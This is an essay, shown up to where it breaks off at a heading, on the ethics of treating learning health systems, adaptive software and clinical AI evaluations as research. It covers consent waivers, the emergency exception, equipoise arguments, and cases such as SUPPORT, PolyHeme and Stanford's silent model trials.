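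In the second article, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), Faden, Kass and colleagues propose a replacement. They start from the Institute of Medicine's idea of a learning health care system, which produces knowledge as part of everyday care and uses it to improve that care. They group clinical trials, quality improvement and much else together as learning activities. An activity qualifies if it involves health services or personal health information and aims to improve clinical practice or the way institutions deliver care.

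Seven obligations then apply. Four protect the people involved, much as older codes do: respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient optimal care, and avoid imposing risks and burdens unrelated to treatment. The other three are new. Health professionals, institutions and those who pay for care must work to reduce unjust inequalities and keep conducting activities that improve care. Patients must contribute to this learning. The obligations have no fixed order, so people have to settle conflicts case by case.

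Faden and Kass's group justifies the patients' duty by reciprocity. Patients benefit from what the system learned from earlier patients, and paying for their care is not enough in return, because the system needs information about as many people as possible. Patients should normally accept reviews of records that do not identify them, or an interview about their care, if the data are secure and the work is likely to improve care. They have no duty to join a randomised trial of an untested device, which would need their express consent. Slides from the University of Michigan describe a sliding scale, on which an activity needs more oversight and more patient authorisation the further it compromises the four protective obligations.

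The clinic's comparison of reminders would probably fall within the patients' duty, provided the clinic told them in general terms that it ran such comparisons. The argument from reciprocity is weaker for a commercial app. Its users may get a better product from one another's data, but the company controls what they get in return, and it can keep what it learns, charge for it, or drop the product.

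### Replies from those who would keep it

Howard Brody and Franklin Miller, who hold that researchers and doctors owe people different duties, replied in the same year. Their paper *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships* concludes that hospitals can become learning health systems without anyone giving up the distinction between research and clinical practice.

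A surgical trial in two Norwegian hospitals illustrates this dispute. The hospitals tested a 20-item version of a safety checklist that the World Health Organization designed in 2008. Five surgical specialties adopted it one after another, in random order. Nurses recorded whether surgeons complied, and the researchers took patients' outcomes from electronic records. The ethics committee advised that this use of anonymous routine data was service improvement and needed no further approval or consent.

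Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018), in *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*, think the committee was wrong. They argue that the trial was research because the investigators themselves offered their findings as evidence for others. They also count the surgeons as subjects, because the trial changed how they worked. The surgeons' employers might have pressured them to take part, and the results might have shown their work to be substandard. Under Faden and Kass's framework, surgeons and patients would have had a duty to take part once an oversight panel had found the risk minimal. Goldstein and colleagues find this framework the most persuasive of the alternatives to ordinary review, but they see no compelling reason to oblige people to take part in research, and they object that it doesn't detail how it would fit existing law. They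 would keep the existing definition of research and match the depth of review to the risk.

Caldes and McCormick (2017), in *Rethinking the Belmont Report*, remove part of the disagreement by separating the question of whether an activity is research from the question of how much oversight it needs. If regulators redefined low-risk studies as practice to reduce paperwork, those studies would also be exempt from the ethical standards for research, including the duty not to exploit people. Caldes and McCormick would keep the standards and lighten the review. This answers the complaint about overprotection but does not help the inexperienced surgeon's patients.

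Jansen (2025) argues that studies comparing treatments within ordinary care often need more rigorous consent than proponents of learning systems suggest, and that clinical equipoise can help to identify which practices require greater openness with patients.

Patients may not be able to tell research from care, whichever definition is used. According to a meeting summary from the MRCT Center (2024), which works on the conduct of clinical trials, the two blur conceptually when a hospital designs its care to produce knowledge without making it any less personal. They blur in practice when, for example, researchers randomly assign whole hospitals to different procedures. Someone who comes in for a routine operation may then not know that a trial is under way, or which parts of their care come from the trial and which from their doctor's judgement.

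The official definition also does not produce consistent decisions. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* (Bazaz, Plott and colleagues, 2026) examined the checklists that help American researchers decide whether a project is research or quality improvement. The checklists cover purpose, design, risks and plans to publish. The paper found that the categories remain subjective, that institutions may set different thresholds, and that a board can still overrule the result. In one trial of heart failure care, clinics could take part with either full board approval or a waiver.

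### Other places to draw the line

Random assignment is the easiest sign of an experiment to spot, but the Tuskegee researchers experimented without it, by leaving sick men untreated. Software can also experiment without it. The exploring hiring program picks uncertain applicants by formula, so the same applicants with the same records would always get the same result. Random assignment can also occur where nobody is studying anything, as when a school allocates scarce places by lottery, and where the study serves only the person in it. In an N-of-1 trial, a doctor gives one patient two treatments in random order to find out which suits that patient.

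In a sense closer to the word's ordinary meaning, an experiment varies how people are treated in order to learn from the results. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, gives the example of a city that observes people when it uses location data to measure how densely they gather, but experiments on them when it changes the words on public billboards to see how they move. The experimenter carries more responsibility because they caused the events under study. The distinction is not always sharp, since an anthropologist who lives in a village also changes what people do there. Mollen suggests that the researcher's intention can settle such cases.

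Deliberate variation is a good test of whether an adaptive system has moved from learning to experimenting, but a poor guide to how much that matters. By this test, an app that tries two shades of blue is experimenting. Someone could also argue that the test leaves out Tuskegee, where the researchers set out to observe a disease and withheld care from all the infected men alike. *Delimiting the concept of research* similarly concludes that deciding whether an activity is scientific research requires looking at both its procedure and its function.

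The doctor's duty of care suggests another criterion, that treatment becomes an experiment when the provider chooses something other than what they believe is best for the recipient. This covers the Tuskegee study and also exploration, which means choosing an option that does not currently look best. The criterion is easier to apply to software than to doctors, whose beliefs may be hard to establish. A bandit algorithm keeps an estimate of how good each option is, so an engineer can count how often it chose an option other than the one with the highest estimate.

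This criterion gives odd results for ordinary trials, however. Under equipoise neither treatment looks better, so a randomised trial of two drugs might not count as an experiment. The criterion also covers much routine care, such as when a hospital substitutes a cheaper drug for the one the doctor ordered. Software adds a further difficulty because it estimates whatever the developer chose to measure. An app that always sent the reminder that got the most taps would never explore, yet a quieter message might have served the patient better.

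Coleman (2019), in *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review*, argues that ethics review should not depend on whether an activity is called research. He considers the standard of generalisable knowledge ambiguous and ethically irrelevant, and argues that it misses activities that need review and includes others that do not. He would require review beforehand when an activity exposes some people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, at least if a federal agency conducts or supports it.

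Coleman's trigger captures much of what was wrong at Tuskegee. It also explains why people worry more about the risks researchers impose than the risks doctors impose. Jerry Menikoff, who replied to Kass and Faden in the Hastings report, had earlier described research as intentionally exposing people to risk mainly to answer a question, and only secondarily to make them better. But the trigger would also cover parts of medicine that nobody regards as research. Living kidney donors, for example, have surgery entirely for someone else's benefit, the sort of case that troubled the Commission.

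The larger weakness of Coleman's trigger is that someone must judge the risk in advance. The boards that rated the kidney alert as minimal risk would have had no reason to review the trial. The trigger also does not cover objections unrelated to harm, such as that of the woman who did not want her blood sample to advance cloning.

### Who runs the test

All these criteria concern the activity, but in practice much depends on who carries it out. A scientist needs an ethics board's approval to interview people, but a journalist does not. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the term "boundary problem of research ethics" for the question of what, if anything, justifies stricter ethical demands on research than on similar activities outside it. He found the usual justifications weak. If someone has to do something dangerous, he argued, it is usually better to do it as research, because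 researchers evaluate the result and others can learn from it. He hoped that other sectors would adopt stricter standards of their own, and did not want to relax research ethics.

Mollen argues that whether research is overseen as an experiment also depends on who does it. A university that tests a new technology on the public usually needs ethical approval, while a company or a police force may not. Many companies have ethics committees and codes, but these differ from university review, which is mandatory, imposed by an outside authority and able to stop a study. Mollen considers four reasons that might justify this difference in oversight.

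The first possible difference is that unregulated tests might be less dangerous, but Mollen points out that an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, and that Amnesty International accused the Dutch police of violating human rights in trials of predictive policing, which uses data to estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The second is that the tests might take place in different settings, but universities and companies both run them on streets and websites. The third is that researchers might have different goals, but universities also develop commercial products, and companies also try to solve social problems.

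Mollen is less sure about professional roles. Scientists may owe the public more because they spend public money and depend on public trust, but the police spend public money too, and companies also need people to trust their research. He does not think regulators should place the heaviest demands on whichever profession is most willing to accept them. He admits that his case on this point is inconclusive.

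His counterexamples show that tests by companies and police can do harm, but not that they do so as often as academic studies. If the rates of harm differed, a legislator could defend unequal rules, but it would be better to base the rules on the risk of each test, because knowing who employs the testers tells us little about what a particular test will do to people.

Mollen also argues, independently of these comparisons, that a university and a company working together can place the sensitive part of a study with whichever of them has fewer obligations. The company collects the data, and the academics then analyse it as an existing dataset, which may need no review. Mollen calls this research ethics arbitrage and notes that it could have happened unintentionally in a well-known study by Facebook and Cornell University.

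Equal treatment could mean stricter rules for companies or looser ones for universities. Mollen favours stricter rules but leaves others to defend that choice. He also concedes there is little evidence that ethics regulation makes studies safer. This weakens the case for extending existing review boards to every company, but it does not mean that companies' users deserve less protection than university subjects.

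### Seven activities compared

Suppose the clinic's app predicts which patients will forget their pills and sends them reminders. This example can illustrate seven ways to introduce or improve an AI system.

In a silent trial, the app makes predictions, but nobody sees them and it sends no messages. In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to one user in a hundred, then to one in ten, then to everyone, stopping if something breaks. In a full launch with no comparison, the clinic turns the app on for everybody at once. The other four are retraining on logs, an A/B test, a bandit algorithm and training on user ratings, which the developer uses here to improve the predictions or the messages.

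| Activity | Designed to yield generalisable knowledge? | Random assignment? | Varies treatment in order to learn? | Departs from what looks best for the person? | More than minimal risk for others' benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Yes, if the findings are for others to use | No | No | Only if staff already trust the predictions | No |
| Retraining on logs | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
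| Staged rollout | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes, to catch faults | Possibly, for those who wait | Yes, if a fault could do serious harm |
| A/B test | Depends on who will use the findings | Yes | Yes | Once one version pulls ahead | Yes, if either version could do serious harm |
| Bandit algorithm | Unclear | Often | Yes | Yes, whenever it explores | Yes, if an option could do serious harm |
| Training on user ratings | Unclear | Of messages, if at all | Yes, if the developer varies messages for training | Sometimes | Yes, if a message could do serious harm |
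| Full launch, no comparison | No | No | No | Not if the clinic believes in the app | No, since the risk is not for others' benefit |

The criteria agree most closely on an A/B test of something dangerous that a team runs to inform others. They also largely agree on retraining, at least while the developer only reads records it already has. Early users get a weaker version, but nobody gave it to them in order to teach the system. Their main complaint would be about the use of their data.

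The silent trial and the staged rollout show that the official definition of research can be a poor guide to a project's effects on people. A hospital that runs a silent trial to inform other hospitals is doing research, although no patient's treatment changes. A staged rollout usually falls outside the definition, although its first users may bear a serious risk so that a fault does not reach everyone else. Coleman's trigger excludes the silent trial and covers the staged rollout, but it fits the rollout imperfectly because the first users may also be the first to benefit.

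If the same bandit algorithm chose insulin doses instead of reminders, only the answer in the last column would change, but patients would face far greater danger. This is the best argument for letting risk decide which activities need review. Deliberate variation is still the better marker of where experimentation begins, and it matters to people who object to being tested at any level of risk.

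None of the five criteria covers the full launch. The clinic could expose every patient to an untested app and, because it makes no comparison, would not count as experimenting on any of them. Under Faden and Kass's framework, which does apply, the clinic would still have to consider whether the app gives patients optimal care, and it would be failing in its duty to learn.

### When only the software learns

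The table marks three activities as "unclear" under the official definition because that definition assumes that people want to learn something. A bandit algorithm has no intentions, its engineers designed it to improve the reminders, and the findings may never be shared outside the program.

On a literal reading of the Commission's explanation, generalisable knowledge means theories, principles and statements of relationships. The algorithm might find that frightening messages work best on older patients, and act on this thousands of times, without producing any statement a person could read. On this reading it would not be doing research, however many patients it tried messages on.

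Another reading relies on the commissioners' reason for coining the phrase, which was to separate what a doctor learns about one patient from what a scientist learns about people in general. The algorithm's estimates come from earlier patients and determine what later ones receive, so they resemble the scientist's knowledge more than the doctor's. A doctor also learns from earlier patients, but as a by-product of treating them, whereas the engineers planned the algorithm's learning from the start. The drawback of this reading is that retraining on logs would also be research, even though it varies nothing, because it is meant to make the algorithm do well with people who are not in the logs.

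The distinction between improving a local service and learning about people in general means little for a product as widely used as Cursor's autocomplete feature. This weakens a third possible argument, that the knowledge is only local because it serves one company's product. Hospitals often reason this way about their own routines.

The Common Rule's definition of a human subject raises a similar problem because it refers to an investigator who obtains information about a person. If a program chooses the message, records the response and adjusts itself, it is unclear who the investigator is. The obvious candidates are the engineers, who chose the options, the measure of success and the amount of exploration, and who can look at the results at any time.

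Faden, Kass and colleagues warned in 2013 that hospitals had an incentive to redesign studies so that they would not count as research, even if this made them less rigorous or less useful to others. Adaptive software strengthens that incentive. Under the literal reading, a team is doing research if it examines what its algorithm has found and publishes it for other clinics, but not if it lets the algorithm act on the same findings without reading them. A team that leaves the findings unread avoids review and is also less likely to notice if its app is frightening older patients.

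## When may people be studied without their consent?

A team that submits its project for review can ask the board to waive consent. Under the Common Rule, the board may do so only if it finds, and records, that the study meets five criteria. Four of these date from 1991, and federal agencies added the fifth, on identifiable data, in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software, long allowed research without consent only in emergencies and some military operations. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) changed this by applying the same five criteria to minimal-risk trials of the products the agency regulates.

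Review boards do not always document their decisions to waive consent. In a letter to the University of Washington, the federal Office for Human Research Protections quoted the university's admission that its board had left no record of considering one waiver or of the legal basis for it (OHRP, 2008).

### The five criteria

In 2008 a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended judging whether a study poses minimal risk by comparing its risks with those in the daily life of an average person. Otherwise researchers could expose people in a violent neighbourhood to greater risks because those people already live with danger. People who commented on the FDA rule complained that boards often rate studies of medical records as minimal risk, although linking several records can expose a person in new ways. Some boards make the opposite mistake. *Exception from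 Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* (Casey, Semler and colleagues, 2025) reports that these boards treat any random assignment as more than minimal risk. A device study that the FDA classes as "non-significant risk" may still carry more than minimal risk.

One condition for waiving consent is that the research "could not practicably be carried out" without the waiver. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns its staff that this means the research itself would fail if the team had to ask, not just that consent would be hard to get, as researchers often assume. The kidney alert trial had a good case for a waiver because asking would have spoiled the comparison. HHS's advisory committee listed other acceptable reasons. People who agree may differ so much from those who refuse that the results would mislead, or researchers might have to attach names to anonymous data just to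 contact people. The committee added that boards should not decide on convenience, cost or speed alone.

The FDA takes much the same view, and doesn't allow a waiver solely because an investigator is reluctant to ask for consent. Delay can justify a waiver only if it is long enough to raise ethical or scientific concerns. The agency gives the example of a rare disease study that would have to wait several years for new tissue samples when a repository already holds suitable ones. CHOP notes that if a team plans to telephone some subjects with a questionnaire, it can ask for their consent to the whole study in the same call.

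Researchers can influence whether even a strict board finds consent impracticable, because the board judges the study as the protocol defines it. A team that sets out to study every patient in a hospital makes consent impracticable by that choice, even if a study of volunteers would answer nearly the same question. HHS's committee therefore suggests that boards look for a sound reason why researchers cannot use people who are able to consent. But once the board is satisfied, the waiver can cover everyone, including people the team could easily have asked. One commenter wanted the FDA to require consent from those people, as in emergency research. The agency refused, partly because the requirement would have differed from the Common Rule.

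Other countries set similar conditions. Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, compared 14 guidelines and found that all of them require minimal risk and some version of impracticability. Britain's draft guidance is looser on impracticability, accepting a "disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources". The international guidelines also require the research to have important social value, which the American waiver criteria do not.

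If a study uses information or tissue that identifies people, the review board must find that the study could not practicably use anonymous material instead. Some commenters thought this requirement added nothing to the other criteria. The FDA replied that it makes every board consider confidentiality, which some might otherwise overlook.

A waiver of consent must not adversely affect participants' rights or welfare. Critics object that every waiver takes away the right to refuse, so no study could qualify. The FDA disagreed, but its answer rested largely on the experience of review boards and on the other safeguards. More specifically, HHS's committee advised boards to check whether another law requires consent and whether the people concerned would object if they knew. For example, the placenta has a special meaning in some cultures, so using placental samples without asking could wrong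 the women who gave birth, even though it does them no physical harm.

One commenter cited a review suggesting that many people would refuse to join studies that boards had allowed to proceed without consent. The review proposed that researchers first show that an "appropriate majority" of the target population would agree. The FDA thought this too burdensome, but accepted that boards should consider whether people would object. Australia's stricter guideline requires that there be no reason to think participants would have refused.

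Subjects must receive relevant information after the study "whenever appropriate". Boards often apply this requirement only to studies that deceived people, and HHS's committee thought it did not apply to most studies of old records. American practice may be shifting. Mondaq's *NIH Proposes New Requirement To Share Study Results With Research Participants* (2026) describes a draft policy under which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, would have researchers send participants a plain-language summary of the results.

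### The emergency exception

Some research carries more than minimal risk but involves people who cannot consent, such as patients in cardiac arrest. In 1996 the FDA and HHS created a separate exception for such research. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer subjects a prospect of direct benefit. The HHS text in the Federal Register (1996) also requires investigators to define the period within which treatment can work, and to commit to trying to find a representative who could consent within that period.

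Other safeguards partly replace consent. Before the study, researchers must consult the communities that participants will come from and publicise their plans. They must let patients or relatives decline whenever feasible, tell them about the enrolment as early as possible, and let them end participation. Afterwards, they must announce the results.

Consultation does not give a community a veto, as a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme showed. Ambulance crews gave it to badly injured patients without consent, and residents who objected in advance could wear a bracelet saying so. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA and 32 review boards approved the trial. In 2006 Senator Charles Grassley called it "outrageous" to leave the public to opt out of a "mass experiment". To opt out, a person had to hear about the trial, understand it and be wearing the bracelet when they were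 injured. Critics also made the strong objection that patients could keep receiving PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, even after reaching hospitals that had real blood.

The safeguards are also expensive. Casey and colleagues cite estimates of up to three years and $50,000 per site for the work before a trial begins. They compare two trials by the same research network on emergency intubation, in which doctors put a breathing tube into a critically ill patient's windpipe. The PREOXI trial compared two ways of giving oxygen beforehand, and a board waived consent. It enrolled 1,301 patients at 24 sites in 19 months, for about $1,000 each. The RSI trial compared two common anaesthetics, and the FDA recommended the emergency exception. It cost about $4,000 per patient and ran only at six large academic centres. By October 2024, more than six years after the team finished the protocol, it had enrolled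 about half its patients. Some of the delay came from waiting for grants, although the team needed that money to meet the exception's extra requirements.

In the PREOXI trial, pushing air in through a tight mask halved the share of patients whose oxygen fell dangerously low, compared with an ordinary oxygen mask. Casey and colleagues, several of whom work in the network, estimate that using this method everywhere could prevent up to 40,000 cardiac arrests a year in the US. That estimate is uncertain because only eight patients in the trial had a cardiac arrest, seven of them in the ordinary-mask group. The finding on low oxygen is much firmer, and on that evidence a delay of several years would have harmed patients outside the trial.

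### Does random choice add any risk?

PREOXI got its waiver because both methods were already in common use. Defenders of such waivers argue that doctors often choose between two accepted treatments according to their training or what the hospital stocks. If experts are in equipoise, replacing that arbitrary choice with a random one doesn't worsen the patient's prospects. On this view, the study adds no risk, so consent isn't needed to protect the patient.

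The first part of the argument can be written out. Let a and b be the chances of harm under treatments A and B, and let p be the chance that the patient would have received A without the trial. A trial that splits patients evenly changes the patient's chance of harm by

(½ − p) × (a − b).

Under equipoise the best estimate of a − b is zero, so the expected change is zero whatever p is. This holds only if the patient would otherwise have received A or B, the doctor's choice would not have reflected any useful information about this patient, and a single measure captures all the harm that matters.

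These conditions are hard to apply to SUPPORT, a trial in very premature infants. Extra oxygen helps such infants survive but can damage the retina and cause blindness. Doctors commonly kept oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, between 85% and 95%. From 2005 to 2009, researchers at American hospitals randomly assigned 1,316 infants to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%, and adjusted the monitors so that staff could not tell which group an infant was in. In 2010 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the low-oxygen group and 17.9% in the high-oxygen group. But 19.9% of the low-oxygen infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the high-oxygen infants.

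Parents had signed consent forms, so SUPPORT did not depend on a waiver. But the form at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, relied on the same reasoning as supporters of waivers, stating that because all the treatments were standard care, the study brought no predictable increase in risk. In March 2013 OHRP found that the forms had failed to disclose reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. It argued that the trial had changed the care that many infants received, since doctors would otherwise have used the whole range.

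The leaders of NIH, which had funded the trial, defended it publicly, and dozens of bioethicists signed a letter criticising OHRP's finding. They argued that before the trial nobody had good evidence that the lower range would cost lives. They also pointed out that infants in both groups had died less often than infants at the same hospitals who were not in the trial. That comparison is weak, because the enrolled infants may already have been healthier. Another group of ethicists and physicians sided with OHRP. They argued that the study was meant to find out how oxygen levels affected eye disease and survival, so parents should have been told that these could differ between the groups. In June 2013 OHRP suspended action against the university and promised clearer guidance. Families sued, but the federal courts ruled against them because they could not show that the trial had caused their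 children's injuries.

With hindsight, the trial raised the risk of death by about 1.9 percentage points, half the gap in death rates, for an infant who would certainly have received the higher range outside the trial. It lowered the risk by the same amount for an infant who would certainly have received the lower range. Nobody knew this in advance, so the defenders can fairly say that the expected change in risk was close to zero. But the formula does not cover the many infants who would have received neither target because their doctors would have aimed for the middle of the range.

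The two outcomes also differ in kind. Lower oxygen spared some infants serious eye damage, but more infants died. A later analysis of SUPPORT and four similar trials, covering nearly 5,000 infants, found the same trade-off. Experts may be undecided about which range is better overall, but a parent who cares far more about survival than sight would prefer the higher range, and could have refused the trial and asked the doctor for it. So even where random choice adds no expected risk, consent can protect people's ability to act on their own values.

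The dispute over SUPPORT left the law unclear. In 2014 OHRP published draft guidance that would count the risks of the treatments under comparison as risks of the research. Casey and colleagues think this conflicts with the Common Rule, which tells boards to disregard the risks of treatments that subjects would receive anyway. OHRP never finalised or withdrew the draft. The boards that reject all random assignment are relying on the draft. Other boards have approved trials that together enrolled more than a million Americans without consent in 2023.

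Participants in a 2024 NIH workshop proposed a narrower test. Under this test, a comparison is minimal risk if patients would probably receive one of the treatments anyway, the choice between them varies for arbitrary reasons, a reasonable patient would have no meaningful preference, and clinicians may overrule the assignment. Any extra study procedures must also be minimal risk. A comparison of two common intravenous fluids passes, since patients rarely know there are two kinds. SUPPORT would probably fail on the patient preference condition alone.

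### Between full consent and none

A board that grants a waiver does not have to keep the study secret. Between asking everyone and telling no one there are several arrangements:

| Arrangement | When people learn of the study | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full consent | Before it starts | Each person |
| Broad consent | Before researchers have planned the particular study | Each person, once for many studies |
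| Opt-out | Before or during it | Each person who notices and acts |
| Notification only | Before, during or after it | Nobody |
| Community permission | Representatives learn beforehand, others perhaps never | The representatives |
| Waiver without notice | Never | Nobody |

O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, argue that researchers and boards too often assume there is no reason to tell people anything when consent is not sought. They think informing people is valuable in itself. It shows respect for people, many of whom want to know whether they are in research. It also helps them understand the research and their contribution to it, lets them raise concerns, makes them more willing to cooperate, and gives them grounds to trust the institution. O'Rourke and colleagues would therefore make informing people the default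 and ask researchers to justify not doing so.

Some trials have informed patients even though boards had waived consent. In the TiME trial, which tested longer dialysis sessions, each eligible patient received a document explaining the purpose and procedures, with a number to call to opt out. ACP-PEACE, a study of planning for care near the end of life, used only posters saying that the clinic used anonymous records for research. Patients could call to opt out, but the posters did not describe the study. Posters cost less than talking to each patient, but researchers have little way of knowing who has read them.

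Informing people can also damage a study. Patients who know that researchers are watching may behave differently, and if certain groups opt out more than others, the results will no longer apply to everyone. O'Rourke and colleagues leave review boards to weigh these problems against the value of informing people, but want a compelling reason before anyone loses the right to opt out. In PREOXI, patients or their families received a notice after enrolment, and only two of the 1,301 patients declined or withdrew. This suggests that few objected, but the intubation was usually over by the time they read the notice, so they could refuse little except the use of their data.

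Broad consent suits research that nobody has planned yet. The Common Rule allows researchers to ask people once for permission to store their identifiable data or tissue and use it in later studies. If a person refuses, no board may waive consent for those uses, but a board may still grant a waiver for people who were never asked. An institution that might later want a waiver therefore has a reason not to ask. In 2010 Clare Relton and colleagues proposed a related design for testing treatments, in which patients join a long-term study and agree that researchers may use their data for comparisons. When a new treatment becomes available, researchers offer it to a random selection of these patients and ask only those selected for specific consent. This resembles the randomized consent of the newborn trials, except that the comparison group has already agreed to the use of its data.

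A community's permission can protect interests that its members share. In a lawsuit, members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, said they had given blood for diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and concluded that its ancestors came from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon. The tribe's leaders would probably have objected to these new uses if the researchers had asked them. But leaders can also agree to things that some members would refuse. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 guideline for trials that assign whole groups, says that those in charge of a group may permit a study but may not consent on behalf of its members. The same would apply to a hospital director or the owner of a social network, who may also stand to gain from the results.

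### Should low-risk research escape review?

A waiver lets researchers skip asking for consent, but a board must still review the study. In 2009 Scott Kim and two colleagues proposed nearly the reverse in *Nature*, exempting all minimal-risk research from board review but still expecting researchers to get informal consent from anyone they deal with directly. Research that involves direct contact with people who cannot consent would stay under review.

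Kim and colleagues' main example was a study in Michigan intensive care units, where Peter Pronovost's team introduced a checklist to prevent bloodstream infections. The checklist prevented many deaths and saved at least $175 million. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) then found that the team's review board had wrongly exempted the study from review. OHRP let the hospitals keep using the checklist but stopped the team from evaluating it until a board had reviewed the work. Kim and colleagues concluded that the rules heavily burdened such research with "virtually no counterbalancing good".

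*Exempting All Minimal-Risk Research from IRB Review*, a reply in a research ethics journal, objects that one case of quality improvement does not represent all low-risk research. Patients who agree to treatment have arguably agreed to efforts to improve it, but students whose professor recruits them for an experiment have not made a similar agreement, and may fear for their grades if they refuse. The reply also cites the Havasupai case and the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells doctors took without asking. Her cells became widely used in medical research, while her children struggled to get health care.

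These cases show that research with little physical risk can still seriously wrong people. They are weaker evidence that boards prevent such wrongs. Doctors took Lacks's cells in 1951, before federal rules on review existed, but those rules were in force when the Havasupai gave their blood. In the kidney alert trial, review did not prevent whatever harm the alert may have done, but if the team had been able to exempt itself, nobody outside it would have had to check its judgement of the risk.

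American policy has since moved towards Kim's side. Blizovsky (2026), writing on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that HHS plans to widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to change protocols in small ways. HHS acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the rules differently. As of October 2026, HHS had not published the wording, so it was unclear which studies would escape review or who would decide. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes the administration's view that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". She objects that the administration plans to lighten the burden on researchers when it could have strengthened protections against the risks of AI and electronic records.

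### When the risk is unknown or keeps changing

The rules for waiving consent assume that someone can estimate the risk before the study starts. The regulations define minimal risk by the harm that researchers anticipate, so a team that has not looked for dangers could truthfully report that it anticipates none. The board reviewing a new AI system should therefore require a positive reason to expect little harm, and the best one is a limit on what the system can do. If a bandit algorithm chooses among twelve reminder messages, the board can read all twelve and ask whether the worst of them could hurt anyone. It cannot do this for a system that writes its own messages, so it should require another safeguard, such as a nurse who checks each message and stops the dangerous ones.

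The argument from equipoise does little to justify testing such a system without consent. No patient would receive a new system outside the trial, so p is zero and the added risk is half the difference in harm. Long experience with two old treatments limits how large that difference could be, but there is no such experience with new software. The workshop's test would also exclude most new systems, because patients would not receive them outside the trial.

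The FDA says that a study loses its waiver if someone proposes a change that adds more than minimal risk. This works when a researcher has to file an amendment, but an adaptive system may change without anyone proposing it, and the board's finding then describes a version that no longer exists. A waiver for such a system makes sense only if the board has approved limits on its behaviour and someone checks that each new version stays within them.

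The usual excuse for not asking is also weaker for software. An intensive care team may have five minutes and an unconscious patient, whereas an app can easily ask every user. Developers can still argue that asking would bias the results, or that they cannot describe versions that do not exist yet. But the rules allow a board to alter consent as well as to waive it. It could let a developer leave out the details of future versions, provided that people are told that the system changes, what it will never do, and how to leave. If a system never stops learning, there may be no "after participation" in which to inform people, so they need to be told while they are still using it.

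## How do hospitals decide which AI evaluations need consent?

Hospitals usually test a clinical AI system in stages, and at each stage they have to decide whether to ask patients for consent. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of software that helps doctors choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, describes a typical sequence. Developers build a model and check it on old records, then run it on live cases with its output hidden. Next, a few clinicians use it, then a randomized trial compares it with ordinary care, and finally the hospital monitors it in routine use. Patients in the first stage risk little more than their privacy, but by the later stages the software can change their treatment.

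### Old records and silent trials

At Virtua Health, researchers tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4o could find diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) in radiologists' reports. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* reports that the review board waived written consent on the usual American grounds. The board asked for patients to receive more information only "when appropriate", so it was unclear whether any of them would be told about the study.

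Many systems go straight from tests on old records to the bedside. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting life-threatening responses to infection, cites evaluations which found that fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices had support from prospective trials. Old records can badly overstate how well a model works. *The silent trial* describes a model that scored 0.90 on old records and 0.50 on live data. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. After repairs, the model scored 0.85 in one silent trial and 0.91 in the next. If the team had begun with a clinical trial, doctors would have received worthless predictions.

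*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) explains how Stanford's hospital system runs silent trials. When a clinician signs an order for a blood test, the electronic record sends the patient's identifier to the model. The model fetches the patient's age, diagnoses, drugs and earlier results from the live record, and predicts whether the new result will be abnormal. In ordinary use the clinician would see the prediction on screen, but in a silent trial the software only stores it. Once the laboratory reports the result, a second program pairs it with the prediction, and a dashboard shows how well the model is doing overall and for different groups of patients.

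From 11 January to 15 February 2023, the team ran 12 models this way. All 12 did worse than they had on old records. The sodium model's score fell from 0.79 to 0.71, and the calcium model's from 0.80 to 0.79. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes: patients and practice had changed, some information in the research database was not yet available when the models made their predictions, and the two databases did not match perfectly. The computing cost less than $300, so hospitals with the necessary staff and systems have little financial reason to skip this stage.

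A silent trial leaves care unchanged, but a program reads the records of current patients. Stanford's review board had approved the use of old records with identifying details removed. The live data, which included identifiers, came under hospital operations for "quality improvement", so the more identifiable data went through the route where research rules apply least. In the hospital's defence, its staff already need live records to run the service, and the data never left its own network.

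Other institutions treat this stage as research. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* advises that silent studies typically qualify for expedited review by the board, which must also decide whether the software is a medical device. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review which found that hospitals have no formal guidance for silent trials and that researchers name and report these trials in different ways.

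The sepsis review touches on another problem with hidden predictions. The software may correctly warn that a patient is deteriorating while nobody at the bedside knows. At the start of a silent trial, this doesn't deprive the patient of a proven benefit, since the warning may well be wrong. That justification weakens as evidence builds up that the model is right, so a hospital should decide in advance how much evidence would end the silent trial.

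### Limited use as quality improvement

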